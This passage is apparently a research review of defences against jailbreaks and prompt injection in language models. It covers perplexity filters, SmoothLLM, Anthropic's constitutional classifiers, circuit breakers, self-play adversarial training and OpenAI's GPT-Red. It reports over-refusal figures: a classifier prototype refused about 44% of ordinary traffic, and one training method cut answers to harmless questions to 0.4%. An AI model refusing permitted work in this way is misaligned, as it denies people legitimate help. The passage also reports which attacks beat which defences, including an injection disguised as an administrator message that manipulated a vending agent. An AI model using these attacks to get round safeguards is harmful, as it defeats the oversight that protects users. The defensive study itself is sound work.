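Later papers contradicted that conclusion. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), a filter perfectly separated fixed suffixes from natural prompts on three models, but suffixes adapted to the filter scored well below the natural prompts. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) set its thresholds so that the filter rejected the least predictable 10% of 5,000 harmless messages from real users. The thresholds ranged from 245 to 536 across four models, and the paper's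 search-built prompts averaged about a fifth of the threshold on each model.

Text written by a language model passes such a filter even more easily, because the model picks tokens to which it assigns high probability, and probable tokens give low perplexity. Perplexity measures how predictable the text is, regardless of its meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" 237. Doubling the last letter of the first sentence raises its perplexity to 1,045. A threshold of 1,000, which nearly 90% of GCG strings exceed, would block the sentence with the typo and pass the other two, although they have opposite meanings.

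In tests, perplexity filters have mostly performed poorly against readable attacks. In Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens but poorly against a readable one. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tried 100 publicly available jailbreak prompts on six open models, and the filter caught none of them in 3,000 trials. This result follows partly from the study's definition of the attacks as fluent text with ordinary perplexity. Perplexity filters do catch some model-written attacks. In tests on four models from 2023, one reduced PAIR's success by about a third.

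### Paraphrasing

Instead of blocking a suspicious prompt, a developer can have another model reword it before the target receives it. The rewording should keep the request and lose the exact tokens that make a suffix work. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo for this and measured how often three models answered harmful requests:

| Target | With a GCG suffix | With a suffix, after paraphrasing | Plain request |
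|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing the prompt removed nearly all of the adversarial suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco, but it cannot make a model refuse harmful requests that it would answer without the suffix. Alpaca answered almost every such request, so paraphrasing helped it only slightly, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes refused to reword a harmful prompt.

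Paraphrasing also made answers to ordinary instructions worse, by about 10% on Vicuna and 15% on Guanaco. This was partly because GPT-3.5 Turbo occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it. Paraphrasing should help less against a persuasive prompt written by an attacker model, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the argument or the fictional setting.

### SmoothLLM: a vote over altered copies

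*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) exploits the fragility of GCG suffixes, whose success rate could fall below 1% when a tenth of their characters were changed. The defense makes several copies of each prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and collects the target's reply to every copy. A judge marks each reply as harmful or not, and SmoothLLM returns a reply that agrees with the majority.

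If an altered copy fails to jailbreak the target with probability α, the chance that a vote among N copies stops the attack is

P(stopped) = Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over every t from N/2 to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N, and a tie counts as a refusal. With α = 0.8, a single copy stops the attack 80% of the time and ten copies stop it 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.3, ten copies stop it only 15% of the time, half as often as a single copy. The vote strengthens whichever outcome is already more common, so it helps only if alterations usually break the attack.

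Random character changes usually break GCG suffixes. With more than six altered copies of the prompt, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. PAIR's success fell by about half on Vicuna and GPT-4, and by much more on GPT-3.5. The model must generate a reply to each copy, and the defence makes it somewhat less accurate. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Vicuna's score fell from 77.4% to 71.9% with 20 copies and 5% of characters changed. Robey and colleagues also built a version of GCG aimed at SmoothLLM, which did no better than the original, but they report no such version of PAIR.

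*Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports less favourable results for readable attacks. It tested three ways of altering the copies: swapping characters, inserting new ones, and replacing a continuous stretch.

| Attack | No defence | Swap | Insert | Replace a stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 76% | 48% | 62% | 52% |
| AutoDAN | 90% | 56% | 78% | 74% |
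| The paper's own attack | 92% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

The last attack succeeded more often with the defence on. The paper suggests that altered prompts may fall outside what refusal training covered. This explanation fits two other results. Pratap and colleagues also found that character changes made fluent jailbreaks more successful, and Best-of-N uses random character changes as an attack.

Later versions try to repair the damage. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces character changes with rewordings that preserve the meaning. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, first disrupt each copy and then have a model clean it up. Their guarantee is that the vote stops an attack with probability at least 1 − ε if

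α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)).

For a 95% chance with ten copies, α must be at least 0.89, or only about 0.70 under the exact formula above. In either case, the guarantee applies only if most altered copies draw a refusal, and nobody knows in advance whether a new attack will meet that condition.

### Classifiers that read the request and the reply

A classifier that recognises harmful content can in principle stop both kinds of attack. Checking the reply is promising because a successful jailbreak has to produce harmful content, however strange or ordinary the prompt was. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) applied the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to replies from 13 models under three kinds of suffix attack. With eight tries per request, success rates fell from 54–77% to 6–18%. The classifier blocked about the same share of replies for all three attacks, although some of the suffixes read much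 more naturally than others.

An earlier version of Llama Guard did little to stop TAP from jailbreaking GPT-4. TAP keeps revising its prompts after the filter blocks a reply, which may partly explain the difference.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system that Anthropic built. The system starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining school chemistry and restricts advice on obtaining controlled chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests and replies for every category. The developers then translate and reword these examples or combine them with known jailbreak techniques, and they use a language model to write new attacks from descriptions of old ones. They also add harmless examples to the training data to reduce false alarms.

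They then fine-tune two language models on this data: an input classifier that checks the user's prompt, and an output classifier that checks the reply as the target generates it. At every token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold.

For the main test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single jailbreak to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But this prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

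A second version was much more practical. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, its refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than that of the model alone, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks about chemical weapons from 86% to less than 5%. However, the red teamers never attacked this version directly, so their thousands of hours of testing did not cover the system with the low refusal rate.

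### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing exposed weaknesses in the two-classifier design. They replaced it with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the request, because some replies look harmless on their own. This took 50% more compute to run, so they then looked for ways to reduce it.

Their final system uses a linear probe, a simple formula that reads activations the target has already computed. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about eight billion. The probe checks every exchange. If its score is high enough, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

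final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, about 5.5% of exchanges reached the second stage. The probe and the separate classifier made different mistakes, so combining them was more accurate than using either alone.

Red teamers tried to get each design to answer eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues count a high-risk vulnerability when an attack gets the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

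| System | Added compute, earlier design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in compute. Sharma and colleagues estimated that their design added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model. If the earlier design here added the same amount, the final one adds less than 1%.

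Refusals fell by less than the paper's headline comparison implies. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own reconstruction of the earlier design had a rate of only 0.073%.

The evidence for greater robustness is also weaker than the rates suggest. At the earlier design's rate, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries. If the discoveries were independent, they would find one or none about 12% of the time, so finding only one in the final system could be partly luck. No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Paid red teamers also found none for the version with two separate classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

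Both papers cover only weapons of mass destruction, so the results don't measure protection against jailbreaks for fraud or harassment. People led the attacks in both programmes, though some of Sharma and colleagues' participants used language models to help. Neither paper shows how the classifiers would fare against an attacker model that revises its prompts thousands of times.

### An instruction added to every message

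Adding an instruction takes much less computation than running a classifier. After their main experiment, Hagendorff and colleagues added the same instruction to every message the target received, which was to refuse firmly if any earlier message had requested harmful content or escalated towards it. DeepSeek-R1 then attacked the nine targets again on ten randomly chosen requests, with ten turns per request, for 900 prompts in total.

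Five of the 900 prompts drew a reply with the top harm score of 5. In the main experiment, between 2.3% and 7.9% of individual replies had reached that score, depending on the category of request. The mean maximum harm score fell from 4.02 to 2.55, and the average over all replies fell from 1.84 to 0.86.

A mean maximum score of 2.55 out of 5 also means that some answers may have been partly harmful. The attacker could respond to refusals, but Hagendorff and colleagues did not rewrite its instructions to counter the new defence.

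The paper did not test how the added text affects helpfulness and leaves that question to future research. Helpfulness could fall considerably in long conversations. If a novelist or a nurse raises a dangerous subject early on, the model might refuse harmless questions for the rest of the exchange. The same objection applies to any study that reports only how many attacks a defence stopped.

Hagendorff and colleagues also considered filtering replies with their judge models, and rejected the idea as too slow and expensive. It would be if three large judges read every reply, but the probe in Anthropic's system avoids most of the cost.

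### Twelve defences retested

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences of four types against attackers who knew about each defence and worked to overcome it. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, using either a fixed list of attacks or a general search with limited compute.

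| Type of defence | Defences | Attack success after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Added or rearranged instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| Added or rearranged instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% for both |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for all three |
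| Separate detectors | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Checks that rely on a secret | MELON | 95% |

A standard set of fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence.

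Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker: a gradient search, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposes changes, and more than 500 people in a competition. They consider gradient methods still unreliable and generally recommend the other three. The human attackers did best, collectively succeeding every time on a subset of defences and scenarios where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

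These results need some care when applied to jailbreaks, because most of the tests concern prompt injection. The main exceptions are RPO and Circuit Breakers. RPO adds an optimised text to the prompt, so its failure gives reason to doubt that the instruction tested by Hagendorff and colleagues would stop an attacker who prepared for it. Three of the four detectors are small classifiers, far weaker than a system built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The attackers also had large computing budgets and could see the detectors' confidence scores, which a commercial service could hide. The study therefore shows that determined attackers can defeat these defences, but not how much effort or money they would need to do so on a monitored service.

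Nasr and colleagues say that testing against a fixed list of attacks is not enough to show that a defence is robust, and they ask future researchers to put real effort and computing power into breaking their own defences. In their view, a robust defence must survive automated attacks, but surviving them does not prove robustness. They recommend that human red teamers know how the defence works and that researchers release code that makes outside testing easy. They also warn that automatic judges can be fooled, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

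The tests of Constitutional Classifiers meet several of these requirements. Anthropic described the 2025 system to the red teamers, paid them for success, and gave them feedback on their first submissions. Pratap and colleagues used only prompts already in circulation. Such prompts can show that a defence is weak, but one that withstands them might still fail against an attacker who adapts.

Detectors can still be useful as part of a larger system. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors stop unsophisticated attacks, but found that stacking more of them did not solve the problem. FAR.AI has more confidence in layered defenses. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recommend screening inputs, reasoning and outputs separately, though their tests use only static attacks.

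### A defence from late 2026

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against seven attacks. The defence works inside the model while it generates a reply, and needs no extra training or separate classifier. It measures how evenly the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attention spread evenly over four tokens scores 1, while attention with 97% on one token and 1% on each of the other three scores about 0.12.

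Because ordinary prompts differ in this respect, TERM compares the score during the reply with the score at the end of the user's prompt. If attention stays unusually spread out, it weakens the change that one layer makes to the activations:

new output = layer's input + ω × layer's usual change.

The factor ω is normally close to 1. It falls as the warning signal builds up and can drop as low as −1, which reverses the change. Dang and colleagues do not treat the signal as a sign of harm, because harmless replies can also produce it.

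TERM reportedly stopped at least 97% of attacks on average on two of the three main models tested, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. On all three, it also beat seven other defences and refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Measuring both missed attacks and mistaken refusals improves on studies that count only blocked attacks.

The attacks in this comparison did not adapt to TERM, however, because the defended and undefended models received identical prompts. Using the same prompts isolates the effect of the defence, but Nasr and colleagues found this kind of fixed test misleading. Some of the seven attacks may have used search or feedback to write their prompts, but prompts adapted to an undefended model do not show whether the attack could also adapt to TERM. A stronger test would run each attack again with TERM switched on and let the attack respond to the defended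 model's replies.

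## Trials of training models against machine-written attacks

Developers can also change the model itself through adversarial training, in which they attack the model during training and teach it to resist the attacks that succeed. They build new attacks as the model improves, so they can adapt the attacks to the defence.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested a simple form of adversarial training, mostly on text classifiers such as spam filters. In each round, they built 200 new attacks on the current model, usually with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, a mix of attacks from the pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds.

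### Overfitting and over-refusal

A model may learn to resist only the attacks it trained on, so Howe and colleagues tested their classifiers against other attacks too. Training on attacks that added a string to the end of a text also protected the classifiers against a weaker suffix search. When the string came 90% of the way through the text instead, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. No model reliably resisted a string placed at the start.

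Training against token search also gives little protection against attacks written by a language model. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tested R2D2, a model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained against GCG, alongside a Mistral model with ordinary refusal training. The table shows the attack success rates:

| Attack | Ordinary refusal training | Trained against GCG |
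|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% |
| TAP, with prompts built on another model | 85.8% | 68.7% |
| Start of a harmful answer supplied | 95.0% | 46.9% |

The two models also differ in other parts of their training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of training against attacks. R2D2 also scored lower on a test of conversational ability (6.00 against 7.60).

The other hazard is that a model can resist attacks by refusing anything that looks like one. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, tested a published form of adversarial training that perturbs a model's internal activations instead of its input. The training almost eliminated harmful replies, but the share of harmless, dangerous-sounding questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

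### Circuit breakers

In 2024, Zou and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by training on harmful answers instead of attacks. As with classifiers that check replies, the form of the prompt should then matter less. Their method, circuit breakers, compares the model's activations with those of a frozen copy of the original. On harmful answers, it penalises similarity:

loss = max(0, cos(original activations, new activations)).

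The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if the original activations are (3, 4), new activations of (4, −3) bring the loss to zero. The method penalises any change to the activations on ordinary conversations, which preserves the model's usefulness. Across nine attacks and plain requests, the average success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of conversational ability.

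Later tests were less favourable. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Schwinn reached 100% success by altering the numbers that represent the input, which a chatbot's users cannot do. The defence held up better against suffixes. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), which generates them with a language model, succeeded on only 10 of 520 requests. But Best-of-N and Crescendo each succeeded more than half the time against models with circuit breakers, and the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues succeeded every time. How well the defence works therefore depends more on the form of the attack than its design suggested.

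### How self-play training works

In the self-play system of Liu and colleagues, who first posted their work in June 2025, a single model plays both attacker and defender. Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks a request, which is harmful half the time and harmless the other half.
2. As the attacker, the model rewrites the request. It disguises a harmful request and makes a harmless one look suspicious.
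3. As the defender, the same model replies to the new version without access to the attacker's reasoning.
4. A separate classifier decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights using the rewards for both roles.

The defender earns one reward for a harmless reply and another for refusing only when it should. The attacker's score is the reverse. If each reward is worth one point, the main outcomes are:

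| Request | Reply | Defender's points | Attacker's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

A defender that refused every request would average one point per round, while a perfect defender would average two. The harmless requests matter because without them, refusing everything would be a perfect strategy. The attacker also earns a separate reward for preserving the original intent of the request, which keeps the mix of harmful and harmless requests balanced.

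Liu and colleagues prove that the defender's replies are safe for every prompt if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. If some prompt still led to a harmful reply, the attacker would use it, and the defender would do better by refusing. However, the proof defines "safe" as safe according to the judge, and real training may never reach an equilibrium.

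### Why attacks lose variety

An attacker model rewarded only for success has little incentive to explore once it finds an attack that works. Perez and colleagues saw this in 2022, when most of their trained attacker's questions ended up containing the same word. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it ended up using a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. A defender trained on those attacks would learn little about other tactics.

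When the defender also learns, as in self-play, a repeated tactic stops earning rewards and the attacker has to find another. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks. Private reasoning before each move also seems to increase variety, since self-play without it produced the least varied attacks of the methods compared.

### Results when one model plays both sides

The most useful baseline for self-play is the same model trained only as a defender, on a fixed set of attacks. On adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, Qwen2.5-14B originally gave harmful replies 74.2% of the time. Training on fixed attacks cut this to 50.5%, and self-play cut it to 37.2%. The self-play model still answered 96.3% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous. On another set of jailbreaks, the two kinds of training did about equally well. The model gave harmful replies 10.4% of the time after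 training on fixed attacks and 10.6% after self-play.

Liu and colleagues also ran three automated attacks on models before and after self-play training:

| Attack | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 29.7% → 14.8% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 21.8% → 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 51.8% → 45.2% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 17.0% → 10.5% |
| X-Teaming | 88% → 62% | 88% → 80% | 76% → 66% |

X-Teaming, which spreads its attack over a conversation, still succeeded most of the time. Each training game had only one attack and one reply, so the defender was never trained against gradual escalation.

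In January 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, introduced a similar system called Safety Self-Play. A judge scores each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful), and the rewards are

attacker's reward = (score − 1) / 4,

defender's reward = (5 − score) / 4.

A score of 4 therefore gives the attacker 0.75 and the defender 0.25. The system also keeps a pool of past failures from both roles, so that the model does not forget difficult cases. It chooses which to replay by calculating

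priority = (1 − latest reward) + c × √(ln N / (n + 1)),

where N is the number of cases in the pool, n is how often the system has replayed this one, and c sets the weight given to neglected cases. With N = 100 and c = 0.5, a case with a reward of 0.2 and nine replays has a priority of 1.14. A case with a reward of 0.4 and no replays has a priority of 1.67, so it comes first even though the model handles it better. Once the reward passes a threshold, the case leaves the pool.

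On Qwen2.5-7B, Safety Self-Play cut GCG's success rate from 85.2% to 1.7% and PAIR's from 80.4% to 2.4%. The rates under the strongest rival defence, ACE-Safety, were only slightly higher, at 2.5% and 3.1%. Safety Self-Play without replay left them at 4.7% and 5.5%. Since GCG is a token-search attack and its success rate fell sharply, training on model-written attacks may protect against token search better than training on token-search attacks protects against model-written ones.

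These results are hard to compare with those of Liu and colleagues because PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B before any defence was 80.4% in one study and 30.5% in the other. Safety Self-Play also reports the same Vicuna result as 5.1% in one table and 10.1% in another, so small differences deserve little weight.

Safety Self-Play also trained only on harmful goals, and its rewards did not penalise unnecessary refusals. On an over-refusal test, the Qwen model refused 25.3% of harmless requests, the lowest rate among the five defences compared, but the comparison leaves out the undefended model. The Qwen model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell from 79.5 to 72.6.

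The training also produced an attacker that succeeded on 59% of requests against GPT-4o and 31.5% against Claude 3.5, about the same as an attacker trained with an explicit reward for variety. Its attacks therefore worked on other models even though it had practised against a copy of itself.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI used self-play on a much larger scale to train GPT-Red, an attacker model for internal use. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues report in *GPT-Red* (2026) that the training took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of recent GPT-5 models. The work is mainly about prompt injection, not jailbreaking. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to find prompt injections against its browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

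GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against a group of separate defender models. In each round, the program gives a defender a task, such as searching the web or editing code, and chooses one place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as an email or a web page. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as leaking simulated private data. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final attack.

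Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider could not control. GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it gains little by giving up on the task.

In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The researchers therefore used many defenders with different strengths. When they trained an early attacker against nine fixed defenders, attacks found for one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker adapted to each defender.

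A smaller controlled experiment gives the best evidence that self-play helps the defender. Wallace and colleagues compared defenders trained against a learning attacker with those trained against fixed ones. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust, even when the fixed attacker could also test its drafts.

### Human testers and a vending machine

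OpenAI tested GPT-Red outside its training tasks by recreating scenarios from a public prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red teamers in 13%, according to the company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

Self-play training explains only part of the gap. GPT-5.5 without that training roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack, and did much better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss.

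OpenAI then set GPT-Red against Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. Vendy talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation of it, where it could see which actions the agent took. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50, ordering a new item worth more than $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. GPT-Red disguised the successful attack as a message from a trusted administrator.

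This result covers only one agent, but it shows that an attacker can do most of its work in a simulation and then succeed on a real system. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-Red later found prompt injections that copy themselves between simulated agents.

### How much GPT-5.6 improved

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6. One class of attack, in which the injected text imitates the target's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI says it checked for unnecessary refusals and reports that the model's normal abilities were unaffected.

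Indirect injections, which reach the model through material such as web pages, worked more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports an average success rate of 3.77% per attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 25 of them would have about a 62% chance of at least one success. With a success rate of 0.05% per attempt, that chance would be about 1%. Real products may have other safeguards, so neither rate gives their chance of a breach.

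The comparison with GPT-5.1 also spans several generations of models. Earlier versions of GPT-Red helped train some of the models in between, and much else changed too, so the improvement can't all be due to the final GPT-Red.

### Do the gains carry over to jailbreaks?

Training may work better against prompt injection than against jailbreaks because the model can learn a fairly general rule not to follow instructions in text from a web page or a tool. A jailbreak comes from the user, whose instructions the model should normally follow, so the model has to judge whether the request itself is harmful.

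GPT-Red trained on some jailbreaks, including conversations that gradually move towards a harmful request. For these, a judge scored how close the reply came to a maximally harmful answer. But Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and on multi-turn attacks. They also rejected jailbreaks that did not look like plausible user conversations, which probably excluded most strings like those GCG produces.

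The most direct evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update to the model's safety documentation. OpenAI tested an August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, without the classifiers it uses in production, against multi-turn jailbreaks that adapt to the model's replies. The model performed "comparably to recent predecessors". If training on prompt injections greatly improved resistance to jailbreaks, the model should have done clearly better than its predecessors.

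This is not conclusive, because OpenAI calls the jailbreak results directional and is still changing the test. It also ran the model at its lowest reasoning setting, while the GPT-Red evaluations used roughly the high setting. Some of the earlier models may also have benefited from similar training. Still, the large gains against prompt injection do not show similar gains against jailbreaks.

### Testing with the attacker used in training

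OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train GPT-5.6 and to test it. A test like this can show whether the model learned from the attacks, and it allows a fair comparison between model versions because the attacker stays the same. GPT-Red could also revise its attacks during the test, which makes the result stronger evidence than one from a fixed list of prompts.

However, a low success rate may only mean that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red's usual methods. During self-play, the attacker's success rate fell when the defender learned to resist a strategy and rose again when the attacker found a new one. A test run just after the defender has adapted could therefore find a low rate that is only temporary. Training GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and testing again would show whether the rate stays low.

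Holding out some of the attacks only partly solves this problem. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on types of task left out of training. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, far below the 99.95% that the 0.05% failure rate might suggest. Scoring errors may have lowered these figures.

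Attacks from other sources are a better test of general robustness. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in the competition's dataset (a check showed that the one apparent success was a scoring error). But those attacks were fixed in advance and written for older models, whereas outsiders who attack GPT-5.6 Sol directly can respond to its current defences.

### Who gains more from extra compute?

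Self-play can continue for as long as a developer is willing to pay for it, but attackers can also spend more. Howe and colleagues measured how the two kinds of spending trade off on a spam classification task. They used Pythia models, a family of open models, with sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. For each model, they estimated how much compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time after different amounts of adversarial training. The relationship was roughly

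attack compute = k × (defence compute)^s,

where k and s are constants for each model and s was always below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. To offset a tenfold increase in the attacker's compute, the defender would have to spend 100 times as much. When both sides double their compute, the attacker gains.

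The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach the same robustness, although training them took more compute. If the trend continues, attacking a large enough model could take more compute than defending it, but none of the models tested had reached that point.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On the spam task, one model was more than 50 times larger than another but was easier to attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) similarly finds that the benefits of size for chat models vary by attack.

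These results may not apply directly to GPT-Red, because Howe and colleagues mostly studied classifiers and used only token-level attacks. An attacker that uses a language model can also improve by switching to a more capable one, since success depends on the capability gap between attacker and defender as well as on compute. OpenAI also sometimes let GPT-Red see the defender's full record of actions and token probabilities, an advantage outsiders lack. The GPT-Red experiments do not measure how much an outsider would have to spend to regain GPT-Red's success rates against earlier models.

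## Tests of deployed systems and reports of incidents

Someone who attacks a commercial chatbot has to get past its refusal training, its classifiers and the provider's account monitoring, usually without knowing how any of them work. Most laboratory experiments remove some of these obstacles. In July 2026, FAR.AI published an estimate of what it costs to jailbreak four commercial models with their safeguards on.

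### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through their paid APIs. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote them because providers tend to block exact prompts that have circulated widely. These techniques can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red teamer chose another 500.

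The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Testing every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so they tested in stages. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. They tested the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

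| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

About 6% of the random attacks were universal on Grok 4.5 and about 2% on Gemini, compared with 77% and 46% of the attacks the red teamer picked by hand. The two sets of attacks succeeded in much the same domains, so expertise mainly made it easier to exploit weaknesses that random search had already found. Protection also varied by subject, and random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models.

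The counts are probably too low. In a sample of 600 replies that people had labelled, the automatic judges missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts. If the judges missed successes at this rate for every attack, one that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, below the 75% mark.

Because the threshold is high, a count of zero universal attacks does not rule out partial success. An attack that works on half the requests in a domain is not universal, but it could be enough for someone who needs only a few answers. Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the answers were accurate.

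### How the cost estimate works

The figures of $58 and $278 are the total spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That implies a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and many of the 63 may be variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tries candidates one at a time, tests each on eight requests, runs the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first success. The expected cost is roughly

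cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (1/w) × r,

where c is the price of a query, s is the share of candidates that pass the first test, w is the share that pass both, and r corrects for overlap between the successful attacks. If they are all distinct, r is 1.

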